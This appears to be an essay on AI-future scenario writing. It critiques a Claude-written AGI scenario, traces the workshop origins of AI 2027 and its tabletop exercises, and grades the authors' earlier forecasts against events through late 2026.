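In Claude's scenario, Google DeepMind creates an AGI called Nexus in late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic catch up by early 2027, and China is six to eight months behind. By then the United Nations Security Council has also set up an international body to oversee AI, with real enforcement powers. Nexus and its competitors become superintelligent by mid-2027. By 2030 people and AI cooperate within a stable framework, and humans are still in charge of their lives.

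One commenter called this wildly optimistic and "vacuous" about how people had solved or avoided the difficult parts, but added that the same could be said of almost any human who writes a scenario that goes well. The criticism is fair. For example, Nexus improves itself within "carefully defined safety bounds", but Claude doesn't say what the bounds are or why a system rewriting its own design would stay inside them. The UN body appears within months of the first AGI, but Claude doesn't explain why the United States and China would both accept it. Claude also mistakenly attributes constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic developed, to DeepMind.

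Yet Claude answered nearly all of the template's questions, often in order. It gave a date, a developer, a training method, safety measures, the reactions of three governments and an ending. So the questions help a writer remember what to cover, but a writer can answer all of them without explaining how anything happens. Asking "Who decided that, and why did it work?" would be a more useful follow-up to a scenario like this.

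Claude also didn't quite follow the organisers' request for a best guess. It ended by noting that the scenario assumed relatively optimistic outcomes for several critical problems, and that the timeline might be too slow or too fast. A best guess should lean towards good outcomes only if the writer thinks they are more likely. Human participants can make the same mistake, but an organiser in the room can ask them whether they really expect those outcomes.

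December 2026 looks too early for AGI, since DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in an interview that it was two to three years away (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

Claude's scenario was one attempt by one model, probably with no further guidance, so it is weak evidence of how well AI could write scenarios even in 2024. It is more useful compared with Kasten's. Kasten made an odd claim, gave a reason for it, and got replies about chip production and what counts as superintelligence. Claude's scenario gave no mechanism to dispute, so the commenter could only point out the omission.

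## From the workshops to AI 2027, and how the written forecasts have fared

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It is a narrative organized by date that starts in mid-2025 and follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems gradually take over its research. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. They also published separate forecasts on questions such as when AI would automate coding and what goals it might have. They said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and weren't recommending anything.

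The story contains many numbers that a reader can check later. For example, OpenBrain's rivals are 3 to 9 months behind it, and its Agent-1 model takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4.

### A year of drafts

People at The Curve had 75 minutes to write a scenario, while *AI 2027* took about a year. Its team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped it all and started again. They weren't aiming for any particular ending, and the one they reached became the "race" ending.

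They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. It is therefore at least partly a story written to reach a chosen ending, which Kokotajlo had objected to in 2021, and is weaker evidence of what they expected.

Hundreds of people reviewed the text, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. In the first workshop, each scenario had two readers.

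The team has also run more than 30 tabletop exercises, about 25 of which informed the scenario. In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing roles such as governments and companies. They start in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder, China has stolen a copy, and both sides are speeding up their research. The team chose that date because it is the last point at which they feel the scenario is anything like a robust prediction. Most exercises end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few exercises have escalated to a third world war.

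A lone writer can have a government sign a treaty to serve the plot, as Claude did with its UN body, but in an exercise the person playing that government can refuse. Past players include AI company researchers, congressional staffers and journalists, so the results reflect what fairly well-informed people think a government would do, which may differ from what it actually would.

### How much came from the workshops

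Many people from the earlier exercises worked on the scenario:

| Person | Earlier part | Part in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Wrote the 2023 stages, co-led the session at The Curve | Lead author |
| Eli Lifland | Co-organised the first workshop, co-led the session at The Curve | Author |
| Romeo Dean | Co-organised the Harvard version | Author |
| Thomas Larsen | Co-led the session at The Curve | Author |
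| Jonas Vollmer | Co-led the session at The Curve | Gave feedback, helped run the exercises |
| Nikola Jurkovic | Co-organised the Harvard version | Co-wrote the timelines forecast |
| Oliver Habryka | Hosted the 2023 debate | Helped build the website |
| Ajeya Cotra | Took part in the 2023 debate and the first workshop | Reviewer |
| Dave Kasten | Wrote a scenario at The Curve | Reviewer |

The AI Futures Project credits all of them but doesn't mention the workshops. AI 2027 names trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes as influences, but not the workshops.

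The workshops' influence on AI 2027 is therefore inferred from the people and method the two projects share. The shared people are good evidence of a connection, but the shared method is weaker evidence because Kokotajlo had already written a history one period at a time in 2021. Alexander recalled in Astral Codex Ten that the 2021 essay had promised a sequel, which never appeared while Kokotajlo was at OpenAI and had less freedom to speculate in public. Lifland and Dean also began drafting the scenario in the same months as the first workshop, so ideas could have passed in either direction.

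The conditional forecasts were new in 2023 and have no obvious counterpart in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* instead encourages disagreement by offering $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The authors also look for people who will bet against them.

Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025), in *A Medium Scenario*, responded with a story in which AI has large effects without becoming superintelligent. By spring 2027 companies can buy AI workers good enough for most office jobs, and by summer they have nearly stopped hiring people for them. Teenagers spend 55% more time on social media, where AI now generates much of what they see. But about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models, and AI research is hard to automate because it needs those people. This is close to what Erdil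 and the others disagreed about in 2023. The three writers said they wanted to illustrate a plausible future rather than predict it exactly, a lower standard than the workshops' best guess.

### The problem with detail

The main objection to a single detailed scenario is that every added detail makes the whole story less likely, yet can make it more convincing. If a story has ten turning points, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones did, the whole story has a 35% chance of coming true. With twenty, it has a 12% chance.

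Readers may not make that correction. People tend to think an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the "simulation heuristic". Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes a related problem, anchoring, where someone's first estimate of a risk becomes the basis for all their later ones. Anchoring is more likely when planners work from a single scenario.

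Lifland agreed in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he told Filan that working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if the hypothesis is unlikely. The team tried to make the story as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

That is a reasonable answer to someone who complains that the story probably won't come true as written, but it doesn't help a reader who believes the story too much. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* to prevent misunderstandings about the year in its title. They explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later.

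The most likely year can be several years earlier than the median. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later years, their most likely year is 2027 but their median is 2030. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when he published AI 2027, in which one exists by April 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* discussed these problems in October 2025. A story has to follow one path, and it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so readers can't see which parts the writer is sure of. Footnotes and separate forecasts help, if people read them. Writers can also become more confident after filling in the details while still being confused about the parts they skipped. The project thought that outside reviewers could catch some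 of this, and that abstract arguments leave even more confusion in place.

It described anchoring as perhaps the biggest risk. Its remedy was to write several scenarios with different starting conditions and to prefer policies that would work in many of them. The workshops already had this variety, because each participant wrote a different future.

### Writing a story to test a policy

*Scenario Scrutiny* mainly argued for a new use of scenarios, in which someone with a policy proposal tries to write a plausible story where the policy makes the world better. The AI Futures Project thought this exercise would expose problems in many proposals.

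For example, a person who wants the United States to beat China to AGI has to write what happens next, such as what the country would do with a one-year lead. Someone who proposes retraining displaced workers has to say which jobs they move to and how long until AI can do those too. An international agreement may work in a scenario only because the writer forgot that each country would look for ways to break it.

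While writing *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, the AI Futures Project found a gap in its own plan. In the story, the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder. The writers realised that neither country could easily check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They went back to an earlier point in the story and added an urgent programme to develop it, and this changed which policies they thought should come first.

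The project's argument about legal liability is less convincing. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't know whether its Agent-4 is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law making developers pay for harm wouldn't change what OpenBrain does next, so liability appears to fail. But someone worried mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a story in which courts still work and liability matters. A policy can therefore fail the test because it is bad or because the tester chose the wrong future. The project accepted this and said the two sides could then discuss which future was more likely. For a policy meant to help only a little, it suggested asking how much the writer had to change the expected story before the policy made a difference.

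The project also told writers to ask whether each actor has done everything that serves its interests. One reader objected that real leaders often act on ego or whim. The project had partly anticipated this in a footnote, which allowed actors to make mistakes but asked writers to explain the mistakes.

Passing the test isn't enough to show that a policy is good. The project compared the test to asking construction firms for a blueprint. A client should want to see one, but providing it doesn't entitle a firm to the contract.

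### The 2023 stages in hindsight

Lifland and Griffin had listed putting forecasts on record as a reason to write scenarios. Kokotajlo's six stages from 2023 are old enough for a first check. He returned to them in a comment in 2026, probably early in the year. (The people who replied treated the end of 2025 as past and the last quarter of 2026 as still to come.)

Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, the continually learning AI coworker, a few months late. He admitted that AI didn't yet have true continual learning, although companies were updating their models about once a month. Others weren't sure that AI counted as a coworker for anyone but programmers. Kokotajlo agreed that the world was at stage 4 in some ways and stage 3 in others.

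One commenter pointed out that if the world really was at the stage 4 that people had imagined, the old answers implied a 90% chance of AGI within about two and a half years for Kokotajlo, 75% for Cotra and 30% for Erdil. The commenter thought all three would now give lower probabilities. Kokotajlo's published forecasts support this in his case. At the start of 2026, his median for the full automation of coding, which he expected before AGI, was late 2029.

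Erdil could not remember how he had read stage 4 when he answered 30%. Since he didn't now give superintelligent AGI a 30% chance over the next few years, he concluded he must have had something more impressive in mind. He also said AI had moved faster than in 75% to 80% of the futures he had imagined in late 2023. He thought progress would have had to be in the fastest tenth to justify going from 6% to 30%.

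His old numbers put a similar limit on how likely he thought stage 4 was. Suppose he had given it a 20% chance:

20% × 30% = 6%

That already accounts for his entire 6% for AGI by 2027, so he can't consistently have given stage 4 more than 20%. The same calculation gives a limit of 27% for Cotra and 56% for Kokotajlo. If stage 4 did arrive close to its date, something happened that Erdil and Cotra had thought fairly unlikely. But Erdil says it didn't arrive, at least as he had understood it. Nobody can check this because he never wrote down how he understood stage 4.

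Another participant suggested multiplying the time to each stage by 1.7. Counting from November 2023 to the middle of each quarter gives these dates:

| Stage | Original date | Stretched date | When the participant thought it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: general assistant | Q3 2024 | February 2025 | Q2 2025 |
| 3: bigger model, better software | Q1 2025 | End of 2025 | Q4 2025 |
| 4: AI as a coworker | Q3 2025 | November 2026 | |
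| 5: AI does the AI research | Q1 2026 | September 2027 | |
| 6: superintelligent AGI | Q3 2026 | July 2028 | |

The participant dated stage 3 to when they felt comfortable letting AI write code without checking all of it. The fit is good, but they chose the factor after seeing when the early stages happened, so the fit is only weak evidence about the last two stages.

Kokotajlo replied that his median had been one to two years slower than the scenario, which puts superintelligence between the third quarter of 2027 and the third quarter of 2028. The stretched date falls near the end of that range. A reader who graded the six stages as his forecast would therefore judge him too harshly, though he had said elsewhere in the debate what he expected.

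### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contains more numbers, so Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could compare it with events more precisely in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. If a measure rises by some amount in six months in the story but takes twelve in reality, progress on that measure is at 50% of the story's pace. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the story's, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. They raised the figure to about 75% in July.

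The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. One critic noted that AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of what the story predicted, and that the overall figure came more from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies' revenue had since passed the story's prediction.

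By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, since the Chinese government did not seem to have merged the country's AI projects. The story had China's best models about six months behind America's, while by one measure the real gap was about four months. The largest quantitative error concerned how much the public thought about AI, although Lifland and his colleagues wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure it.

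Kokotajlo used the comparison to make a new forecast. His method was to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly on track, and adjust the remaining dates to match the pace so far. At 75% of the story's pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. At 60%, it would do so in early 2028. He gave this method little weight compared with the team's mathematical model, and it moved his forecast forward by one month.

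### Back to 2027

The authors' expectations moved away from 2027 after publication and then returned. Lifland's median forecast for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. The next month, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had.

The forecasts changed direction in 2026 and moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models were completing longer programming tasks than the team had expected. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought AI would need to manage, at an 80% success rate, from three years of a person's work to one.

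The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in response to a report by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The team took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

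All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. At that point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The superhuman AI researcher closely resembles stage 5 of the 2023 scenario, the stage that took Erdil from 30% to 95%. Its arrival in 2027 would also count against *A Medium Scenario*, in which people are still better at AI research that year.

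The team reached its new dates partly by keeping only the simulated futures in its model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date is the least reliable, because it comes from a small set of simulations in a model that had just made a large error, and the team hadn't been able to settle on an explanation for the error. METR's estimate is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end AI would have contributed a factor of only about 1.2.

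In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. He considered a plan bad if it needs more time than that or has no fallback in case AI takes longer.
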